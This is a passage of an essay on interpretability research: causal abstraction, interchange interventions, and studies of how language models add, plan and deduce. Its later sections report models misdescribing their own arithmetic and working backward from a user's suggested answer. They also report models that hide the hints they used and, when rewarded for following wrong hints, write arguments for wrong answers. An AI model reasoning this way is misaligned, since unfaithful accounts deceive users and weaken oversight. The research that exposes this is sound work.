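One can't tell from the decisions of Sun and colleagues' small model whether it skipped forming a belief, because a model that formed one first could have made the same decisions. Good training results don't reveal the process either. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues point out in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that many settings of a network's weights can fit the training data equally well, and that some of them solve the problem in quite different ways. Developers may find out which solution they have only when the network is given unfamiliar cases.

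Sometimes even testing a network on unfamiliar cases doesn't show how it reasons. Suppose two networks add three numbers, one by computing (a + b) + c and the other by computing (b + c) + a. They give the same answer for every input, so no test of their answers can tell them apart.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) test what information a network uses by changing its activations and seeing what happens to the answer. A probe trained to predict a + b from the activations could succeed even if the network doesn't use that sum to produce its answer. The paper describes a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

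### Swapping activations between runs

The method starts with a hypothesis stated as a simple algorithm, such as "add a and b, then add c". The tester picks out the activations that might hold a + b, then runs the network on one input while replacing those activations with the ones it produced for another input. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention.

Suppose a tester runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). The first input normally gives 6. In the second run, the activations that supposedly hold a + b should hold 9. If the tester copies those activations into the first run, 9 should replace a + b while c stays 3. The output should then be 9 + 3 = 12 if the network follows the algorithm.

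A network that adds b and c first can also pass this test. An answer of 12 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, even though neither input adds up to 12 by itself. Suppose the network has one middle layer with two places, which hold a and b + c. For (1, 2, 3), these are 1 and 5. If a tester wrongly assumes that the second place holds a + b, they will replace the 5 with the other input's value, 5 + 6 = 11, and the network will answer 1 + 11 = 12. This matches the algorithm's prediction because a and c are both 3 larger in the other input. If the other input is (4, 5, 9) instead, the algorithm still predicts 12, but this network answers 1 + 14 = 15.

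Testers therefore need many swaps. If every digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely, the mistaken hypothesis will predict the right answer in only 6.7 percent of swaps of the place that holds b + c. Swapping the place that holds a, or both places at once, raises this to 10 percent. No other choice will work, because this network has no place that holds a + b. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) leave the middle layer in exactly the same state, 1 and 5, so the network has to give the same answer for both after any given swap. But if the swap is supposed to change a + b to 9, the algorithm predicts 12 for the first input and 11 for the second.

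The same experiment could work on the height puzzle. If a model solves it by comparing positions on an internal line, replacing Bo's position with one from a run in which he was the shortest should make the model answer "Bo". A model that just names the last person mentioned has no such position to replace.

### What counts as a match

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) set out the general theory in *Causal Abstraction*. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for how each variable depends on the others. The network may have millions of variables, one for each unit's activation, while the addition algorithm has only a few. An alignment assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of units and a way to translate that group's activations into a value of the variable. Some units may not belong to any group.

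The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if two routes always lead to the same place. On one route, the tester intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the other, she translates the intervention, makes the corresponding change to the algorithm and runs that:

τ(result of the network under intervention i) = result of the algorithm under intervention ω(i)

Here τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω does the same for interventions. The equation must hold for every intervention that the alignment covers. This gives conformity of process a precise meaning, because the algorithm has to predict both what the network does and what it would do if its intermediate results were different.

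The alignment also matters because it specifies where each variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between two models under corresponding interventions does not show where the simpler model's variables are in the more detailed one.

Researchers can rarely try every intervention, and large networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so they usually report a score called interchange intervention accuracy:

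accuracy = swaps after which network and algorithm give the same answer ÷ swaps tried

Ordinary accuracy is the special case of the score in which both inputs in every swap are the same, so the swaps change nothing.

Even a tiny network can get every answer right without fully matching the proposed algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example that is right on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs but has an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25 percent. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, and each can be swapped across 16 ordered pairs of inputs. Six of these 32 swaps give the wrong answer.

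In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on a logic task, which was to classify whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The proposed algorithm compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results step by step into an answer for the whole pair. A classifier built on BERT, an early language model from Google, got 88 percent of the hard test questions right, and swaps showed that it partly followed the algorithm. An older type of network got 46 percent right and showed no such structure.

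### When a variable is spread across many units

Neural networks seldom keep each quantity in its own set of units. Suppose one unit holds 2(a + b) + c and another holds (a + b) − 2c. Neither unit holds a + b, but doubling the first unit's value, adding the second's and dividing by 5 gives it exactly. If a, b and c are 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 9 and −3, which gives (18 − 3)/5 = 3.

A tester can describe the two units in new coordinates, one for a + b and one for c. She changes a + b from 3 to 9, leaves c at 3, and converts back to the original units, which now hold 21 and 3. If the rest of the network computes its answer from a + b and c, it will output 12. The conversion between coordinates is an alignment map, in this case a rotation combined with a change of scale.

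*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduces no hand-built map but finds such maps by training, using a method called distributed alignment search. The tester fixes how many coordinates each variable gets, then adjusts the map until swaps in the new coordinates produce the answers the algorithm predicts. She then measures the score on swaps she held back from training.

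One test case was a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The solver sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair separately, then compares the results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that no groups of units in a network trained on this puzzle matched the algorithm directly, but that they did after the units' activations were rotated.

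### An error and a range of cases

Most networks can't be expected to match a line of reasoning exactly, just as most scientific models can't be expected to match exactly what they describe. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines degrees of match, using the example of El Niño, a climate pattern in the Pacific. A model with one variable for wind and one for sea temperature roughly predicts what a detailed map of both would show.

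Their measure compares the same two routes as before. The researcher chooses a distance d between results, and the error is the largest distance that any allowed intervention on any input produces:

error = max over interventions i and inputs of d(translated result of the network, result of the algorithm)

The algorithm is an α-approximate abstraction if this error is no more than α. An error of zero means that the match is exact.

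Suppose a network does add a and b first, but the place that holds their sum can't store a value above 15. With digits from 0 to 9, the sum exceeds 15 in 6 of the 100 combinations, so swaps at this place give the right answer 94 percent of the time. The largest error is 3, when a and b are both 9. If a and b never exceed 7, there is no error. The algorithm is therefore an exact abstraction of this network over the smaller range and a 3-approximate one over the full range.

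The working definition of faithful approximation left open the error and the range of cases. Here the error is α, and the range of cases is the set of inputs and interventions the researcher allows. She still has to choose both, as well as how to measure distance. An error of 3 might be harmless in an estimate, but if the network is ranking people by height, any error could reverse the order.

She can also replace the worst case with an average. Beckers and colleagues define one version that uses the expected error, which would be 0.1 in this example, and another that uses the probability of an error of at least a given size. Interchange intervention accuracy is also an average, and it counts each swap as either right or wrong. Such scores depend on how often each kind of case comes up. A tester who mostly used small digits could report nearly 100 percent for the network with the limit of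 15, which would mislead anyone who relied on that network for large digits. Readers therefore can't learn much from a score about how faithful the approximation is unless they also know which swaps were tested.

### Does a rock add numbers?

A more serious objection is that the test may be too easy to pass. Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation in 1988. He argued that, on a loose enough standard, a rock implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between states by fixed rules. Suppose the automaton goes through states A, B, A and B. Over four minutes, a rock passes through four different physical states, since its atoms never stop moving. If we label these states A, B, A and B, the rock has gone through the automaton's steps.

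David Chalmers replied that implementing a computation takes more than a sequence of labels. Separate parts of the computation's state must correspond to separate parts of the physical system, and those physical parts must affect one another as the computation's parts do. The correspondence must also cover what would have happened if the system had been in a different state. A rock fails this test because nobody can find a part of it that holds a + b, set that part to 9 and get 12 as the output.

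Interchange interventions change one part of a network and check the effect, which appears to be the test Chalmers wanted, but a network can pass them without carrying out the reasoning in question. Suppose the earlier network that adds b and c first is given an extra layer, before the middle one, that merely copies a, b and c. A tester can group the copies of a and b and translate their contents into a sum, so that 4 and 5 count as 9. If she swaps this group into the run on (1, 2, 3), the network adds 5 and 3, then adds 4, and answers 12, which matches 9 + 3. The network will pass every such swap although it never adds a and b, since that addition happens only in the tester's translation. The swaps show only that the answer depends on a and b through their sum, which is true of anything that adds three numbers correctly.

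In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a much more general result, that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided that there is no limit on the alignment map and a few further assumptions hold. The most important assumption is that every layer keeps all the information about the input. The middle layer that holds only a and b + c breaks this assumption, which is why no map could make the hypothesis hold there. The proof also assumes that the inputs can be listed, that for each layer and each possible answer some state of the layer produces that answer, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Sutter and colleagues think that real language models come close enough to meeting these conditions.

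If the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's answer from them, then produce new activations that make the network output that answer. The map is then solving the problem instead of the network.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent on untrained models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the score can't be evidence that they do it by this algorithm.

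The objection is limited, though, because the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can find it or that it will work on new cases. In the puzzle with two pairs of objects, Sutter and colleagues tried an odd algorithm that first copies one of the objects and then works out the answer in a single step. Even their flexible maps scored only about 50 percent, which they attributed to the maps not being powerful enough. The maps for the mango task also scored low on names that had not appeared in the maps' training.

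### Which maps to allow

An obvious response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. There is some reason to think that networks store many quantities in a form that a rotation can reveal and that later layers can easily read. In the mango experiment, the scores of linear maps rose during training roughly as the largest model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored nearly 100 percent throughout. This suggests that the linear maps detected something the model had learned, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument.

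Simple maps could also miss real structure. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store them in a form that no linear map can separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that stores in this way a variable it uses, but nothing guarantees that all models store everything linearly. A researcher who allows only linear maps may therefore reject the algorithm the network actually uses, but if any map is allowed, the test can't rule out wrong algorithms. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They suggest weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, but have no principled way to decide how much weight to give each.

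Restricting the map also doesn't fix the example with the copying layer, because grouping two units needs no change of coordinates. A tester could also check whether the grouped units have the same values for inputs 4 and 5 as for 3 and 6, as they should if they really hold a + b. The copying layer would fail this check because its units hold the separate inputs. But the check may be too strict for real networks, which often keep other information alongside the quantity they use.

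### A carry that may not be there

Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (November 2026) that linear maps can also mislead. They trained one to find a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". No competent language model follows this rule. Yet swapping the variable the map had supposedly found between sentences strongly shifted Pythia-1b's preference between singular and plural verbs.

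The map had joined two unrelated directions in the network's activations. One direction separates masculine subjects from feminine ones, and the other pushes the next verb towards singular or plural. Similarly, a tester who finds a thermometer and a heater in a house and wires them together makes the house behave as if it had a thermostat. Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can always make such a connection when both directions exist and the activations are far enough apart. They also proved a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

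The same thing can happen with a more sensible hypothesis than that grammatical rule. When people add 27 and 64, they get 11 from the last digits, write 1 and carry 1. The hypothesis that language models also use a carry comes from an earlier benchmark. A researcher can test it by taking the variable thought to hold the carry in 27 + 64 and replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, researchers couldn't find a variable that behaved this way using rotations alone, but they could by following a rotation with a linear adjustment to just two coordinates.

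Two further checks suggested that the model doesn't normally use what the researchers had found with the map. In one, they moved the activations to many points in the two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. If the coordinates held a real carry, sums with a carry should lie where the network gives answers with a carry, and sums without one should lie elsewhere. Instead, both groups lay in a region where the answers didn't change, and the direction separating them was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer by ten. The same test on a real case of subject–verb agreement showed the expected pattern.

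The other check was to remove the two coordinates. The model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1 percent on average. This is good evidence that the model doesn't rely on the two coordinates, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Llama may also use a carry that this map didn't find, so the result doesn't show that it adds without carrying.

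A faithful account of a network's reasoning must predict the result of every swap, but that alone doesn't make it faithful. Before concluding that a model carries digits when it adds, a researcher should also check that its answer depends on the activations in question, and that they change the answer in the way they normally would. Running the same search for a map on an untrained network would also help. If the map scores equally well there, the score isn't evidence of what the model has learned.

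### Prediction as the real test

Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to the triviality result differently. They are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map makes the two match, even if the map is very strange. The problem with such a match, in their view, is that it explains very little. Researchers almost always want to predict what the network will do in new cases, and a map that fits the old cases by brute force doesn't help them do that.

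They compare this with a child who solves the puzzle about pairs using shapes and faces. If she judges each pair and then compares the verdicts, she should also succeed when one pair consists of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, she probably never had the general method. Similarly, the maps that failed on new names in the mango task gave no reason to think the model followed the proposed algorithm in general.

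This approach has had some success with language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite experiments in which researchers used linear maps to find the variables behind a model's answers, then predicted how well it would do on altered versions of a task. One task asks whether a price falls between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars. The model tended to get the new version right when it processed the new input with the algorithm it already used. Examining the variables helped predict whether the model would be right in cases where other methods could fail.

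Their reply leaves open how strange a map can be before it stops being useful, and they expect the answer to differ between brains and networks, and between tasks. It also implies that test results are a matter of degree, since an algorithm may predict a network's behaviour well beyond the cases used to find it, or only slightly beyond them. Someone who has found a place in the network for a + b using sums written in digits could try the same swap on sums written in words, without retraining the map. If copying the activity at that place from "four, five, nine" into "one, two, three" gives "twelve", the case for the algorithm becomes stronger. If it gives something else, the algorithm may still describe how the network adds numbers written in digits, but not how it adds numbers in general.

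## What has been found inside models when they solve problems?

Researchers understand how networks add better than how they solve other problems. Addition has an exact rule, new problems are easy to generate, and several methods give the right answer, so it is well suited to studying conformity of process. The clearest results come from very small networks trained only to add.

### Adding on a clock face

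Three hours after 10 o'clock, it is 1 o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, in which counting starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30 percent of all possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

The network quickly learned the training sums but did badly on the others, as a system that had memorised answers would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 percent. When Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and activations, they found that the network was using trigonometry. It represents each number as an angle, as a clock does with hours, and adds the angles using identities such as

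cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here w is the angle between one number and the next. The network scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. On any single circle, some wrong answers score almost as well, so the network adds the scores from five circles with different values of w. If the five counted equally, an answer 8 too high would score 0.998 on one of the circles, but its total would be only 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

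To check this account, the researchers removed the five frequencies that correspond to these circles, and the network then did no better than chance. When they instead removed the other 95 percent of frequencies, it did slightly better than before. The trigonometric mechanism had grown gradually while accuracy on new sums was still low. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed the memorised answers, so testing only the network's answers would have made the change seem to start later than it did.

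This is strong evidence of conformity of process, but only for one kind of network and one task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that they used different methods. A standard transformer added angles, but a version with constant attention, which can't easily multiply, found the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling 2 gives the right answer, 4. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza method, because the network has to determine which slice of the circle contains the midpoint.

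The pizza method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the method can't distinguish these two sums. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When the researchers left it with only one circle, it got 32.8 percent of sums right, compared with 91.4 percent with three. The standard transformer got every sum right with three circles.

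These methods can be called two algorithms or two versions of one, depending on how detailed the description is. Both place numbers on circles and work with angles, but only a description that mentions the midpoint predicts which sums will cause trouble.

### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, including Llama 3 8B, solve problems such as 226 − 68. They swapped activations between runs to find which neurons mattered. A neuron is a unit that becomes active for certain inputs and then makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent of each layer's neurons, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic performance.

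Many of these neurons follow simple patterns. One responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 percent of the important neurons into types like these. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorised sums. Many rough rules each give a little support to some answers, and the model picks the answer with the most support.

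When the researchers switched off one type of neuron, accuracy on the problems it should affect fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and fell less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a shortage of heuristics. But on the problems it got wrong, those neurons gave the correct answer a little less support in total.

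Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more orderly structure, even though Nikankin and colleagues had also studied two of the three models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 as points on a helix. The helix combines a straight line, which gives a number's size, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle that repeats every 10, for example, gives the last digit. They propose that the models add by rotating these circles, much as the small network did. In GPT-J, components called attention heads first bring the two numbers together. Layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

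To test their helix, the researchers replaced the activations for a number with the nearest point on it, which takes only nine values to describe. At best, this boosted the correct answer 86 percent as much as the real activations did. A helix fitted to the same numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix isn't flexible enough to fit any arrangement of the numbers.

However, the researchers couldn't find the step that combines the two angles, which is the central part of the clock method. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B, which got 98.0 percent of sums right, than in GPT-J, which got 80.5 percent. They suggest that the clock method may be one of several that a model uses together.

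The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 looks like a heuristic when studied alone, but it could be detecting a position on the circle of 10. The accounts mainly disagree about whether the neurons share one computation of the sum. When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the helix from GPT-J's activations for a number, performance suffered about as much as when they removed the activations entirely. This supports a shared representation of the numbers being added but doesn't establish a shared procedure for adding them.

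Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a second network to imitate part of the model using 30 million "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They then traced how the features influenced one another. Because the imitation is imperfect, they tested their findings by changing activations in the original model. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from these successes.

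To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths at once. One estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. The other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got this answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the features behind its answer were those of the same two paths. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately.

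### Steps between the question and the answer

The two paths for 36 + 59 run in parallel, but many problems need one result before another. Small models trained on artificial problems are useful for studying this because researchers know exactly which intermediate results a good reasoner would need. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained models on artificial school maths problems. Before a model wrote the first step of its solution, probes could already identify from its activations which quantities the answer depended on.

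Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, looked for something like credences in transformers trained to predict symbols produced by a process with hidden states. An observer who sees only the symbols can use Bayes' rule to update a credence in each hidden state after every symbol. Because the credences add up to 1, any combination of credences in three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For one process, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. A linear map from the transformer's activations closely reproduced this fractal, although the transformer was trained only to predict the next symbol.

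Both findings come from reading activations without changing them, so they are weaker evidence than replacing activations and seeing the answer change as predicted. A model could complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital, or by having learned that "Austin" often follows words like these. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does both, with one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The direct path wasn't strong enough to keep the answer at "Austin", so the two-step path influenced the answer.

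Newer Claude models also take intermediate steps that don't appear in their output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a way to find, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Anthropic calls the set of these patterns the J-space. When a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" becomes active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

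In another test, the researchers asked the model for the capital, language, continent and currency of France. Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed the answers to "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the replacement would have changed at most one answer. This resembles the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks lacked, since the model can use one representation to answer different kinds of questions.

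When the researchers removed the most active contents of the J-space throughout a text, the model's performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. The model still wrote fluently and extracted facts from a passage about as well as before. So it seems to use different mechanisms for writing sensible-sounding text and for drawing one conclusion from another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper behind Anthropic's post, acknowledges that the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token and captures the model's structure only approximately.

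A shared channel can also be essential without holding any intermediate steps. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) compares models in which one module sends information to another through a shared channel called a workspace. In one model, training left only the sending module able to work out the answer, so the workspace carried the finished answer. In a control model, the receiving module combined what arrived with information in its own memory. The two models were similarly accurate and both depended on the workspace, but they behaved differently when the researchers replaced its contents with those from another run. The first model gave the other run's answer, while the control gave a new answer that combined the transplanted contents with the receiving module's memory.

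Anthropic's experiment with France has a similar logic. The researchers inserted the same "China" each time, but the answer still depended on the question, so what they inserted can't have been a finished answer.

### Working backwards

Some reasoning works backward from a planned endpoint. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second. Features for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote any of that line. When the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time, and often changed the rest of the line to fit. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

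Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that predicting a model's later words from its activations isn't enough to show planning. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict but needs no plan. They require an internal representation that causes the model both to produce a particular word later and to prepare for that word. For example, to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model must first write "an", so it has to select the noun before the article.

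Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from the Qwen-3 family. The two smallest always chose "a". Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. When they switched off the features for the planned noun, the models did worse on these cases. Multiplying the features' activity by five corrected many failures, even in some models that usually got "an" wrong, so those models had part of the mechanism but its effect was too weak.

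Longer plans were much rarer. The larger Qwen models rhymed more than half of their couplets, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that the rhyme affected the words before it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also finds that a network can have information that could support a plan without forming a definite place for planning. Whether it forms one depends on the model's size and design.

Working backwards is useful for writing a couplet but not for finding out whether something is true. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, the value required to get 4 when multiplied by 5. The true value is about 0.755.

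The model worked backward from the suggested answer to a value for the cosine, although its written steps started with the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they suggested other answers, the model wrote steps that led to those. On a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model could work out, it reached the right answer whatever they suggested.

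In this example, the premise depended on the conclusion it was meant to support. That is a worse failure of rational structure than an arithmetic mistake, because the steps would have appeared to support whatever the user believed. But this is a single artificial example, and the method couldn't show why the model used the suggested answer.

### Following a deduction

Logical deduction is closer to the height puzzle than arithmetic is. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models problems such as deciding whether C is true when A is true, B is false, and C means "not A or not B". C is true because B is false. The problems covered 11 rules of logic, and some needed two steps. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

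The researchers blanked out parts of the problem at different layers and measured how much this affected the answer. Facts such as "B is false" mattered mainly in the early layers, the logical expression in the middle layers, and the question in the late layers. To check whether this simply followed the order of the text, they also put the expression before the facts, and the stages stayed in the same order. Around the middle layers, the models also seemed to go back to the facts for the value of each letter in the expression.

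These results show an organised process, but they don't identify the rule the model applies. A model could look up the right facts at the right time and then combine them by a rough heuristic. Chen and colleagues also analysed only pairs of problems where the model got both the original and an altered version right. For Llama 3.1 8B, that was 38 percent of pairs when the facts came first. The model got 64 percent of the originals right in that format, and guessing would get about half right, so some of the analysed answers may have been lucky guesses.

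Models usually do better when they write out their steps. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied models that copy a format of written deduction from worked examples. The models were least certain when deciding which established fact to use, whether to add another fact, and which rule to apply. Most of the remaining text was easy to predict.

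For each decision, the researchers made pairs of problems that differed only in the relevant information and swapped activations between them. About 3 percent of attention heads accounted for most of the effect. Switching off these heads greatly reduced accuracy on two established tests of deduction, while switching off the same number of random heads made little difference. Switching off the original heads also reduced performance on a test of general knowledge, though by less, so they contribute to other tasks too.

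The damaged models could still write facts, rules and conclusions in the correct format, but the deductions no longer worked. As in Anthropic's experiment, the models could still produce text that looked like reasoning after the reasoning itself was damaged. But Nguyen and colleagues' models weren't strong reasoners even before the damage. On the artificial problems, Qwen3-8B got about 65 percent of inference steps right and Llama 3.1 8B about 50 percent. Work like this requires access to a model's weights, so researchers outside the leading AI companies can't do it on the best models.

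### When memory competes with the premises

A model making a deduction has to start from the premises it is given, even when they contradict what it has learned. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on text that contradicted facts they had probably memorised, such as the capitals of countries. Larger models tended to prefer the memorised answer. But changing only the wording of the question shifted the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points, so the preference isn't a stable policy about which source to use. The researchers could read a model's preference directly from its activations, but mainly in the late layers.

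Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, showed that adding a pattern to a model's activations can make it either copy from the text or return to what it had memorised. Making it copy was easier. But the intervention could make a model copy any word in the text, whether or not it was relevant, so copying isn't the same as reasoning from a premise.

Russin and colleagues' height puzzles showed a similar conflict, since models were usually less accurate when the premises reversed a familiar order. The model then has to ignore what it remembers as well as apply transitivity. Hong and colleagues argued in 2025 that a single direction in a model's activations controls the balance between reasoning and memorisation. If so, a tester could check whether a model relied on reasoning or memorisation for a given answer. But, as *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) points out,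 further training may change that direction, so the tester might have to find it again for each new version.

Retrieval can also show in a model's answers. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on riddles and on altered versions with different answers. It measured memorisation by how closely a model could reproduce a riddle's original text. For each standard-deviation increase in memorisation, the odds of a correct answer were 43 percent higher on the original riddles and 24 percent lower on the altered ones. It is not obvious why memorisation would lower the odds on the altered riddles if the models had worked out both kinds from the text.

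### Can a set of heuristics follow a rule?

A model can rely on heuristics and still follow the rule for addition exactly over some range. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining two parts, one that finds the last digit and one that estimates the sum. If the last digit is right and the estimate is within 4 of the true sum, the nearest number with that last digit is always the correct answer.

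The heuristics can also work together in a way that guessing from familiar examples wouldn't explain. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in tables, astronomical records and academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. The model had to predict the year of publication, which it could get by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The replacement worked even though the text didn't look like a sum, and new cases of this kind should count most in favour of a proposed mechanism.

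A model's mistakes could help show which method it uses, though a single mistake often won't. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 in 36 + 59 gets 85. A model that gets the last digit right but estimates the sum as 87 will also answer 85. The difference should appear over many sums, because forgetting to carry only causes mistakes when there is something to carry, while a bad estimate can also cause them in sums like 31 + 54.

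The difference between the methods should be clearer with longer numbers. The usual written method uses the same small table of digit sums in every column, so longer numbers only require more steps. The rule for the last digit also works for numbers of any length. But the estimate has to be within about 4 of the true sum, even when that sum is in the billions. An engineer who found only these two paths in a model could reasonably trust it with two-digit sums, but should expect it to fail on ten-digit ones unless it switched to another method.

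## Does a model's written reasoning reflect how it reached its answer?

Claude 3.5 Haiku had already given its answer to 36 + 59 when it described carrying the 1, so the description couldn't have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it, but it may still be an inaccurate account of how the model reached the answer.

Researchers can sometimes trace a model's computation, as Lindsey and colleagues did for that sum, but their method works on only a minority of prompts. Most tests of written reasoning are therefore indirect. Researchers change the prompt, the reasoning or the model, and see what happens to the answer.

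### Hints that models leave out

One way to catch an inaccurate explanation is to bias a model towards a particular answer and check whether its explanation mentions the bias. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, for instance by giving models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models' explanations left the bias out.

Anthropic reported a similar experiment on reasoning models in April 2025. Its researchers added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or fake metadata that contained an answer. In cases where the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. For a more worrying class of hints, which included a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41 percent of the time and R1 19 percent. The chains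 of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it just to be brief.

Anthropic also trained models in settings where the hints were wrong but following them earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99 percent of the time, but in most settings they mentioned the hints in their written reasoning less than 2 percent of the time. Instead, they often wrote an argument for the wrong answer.

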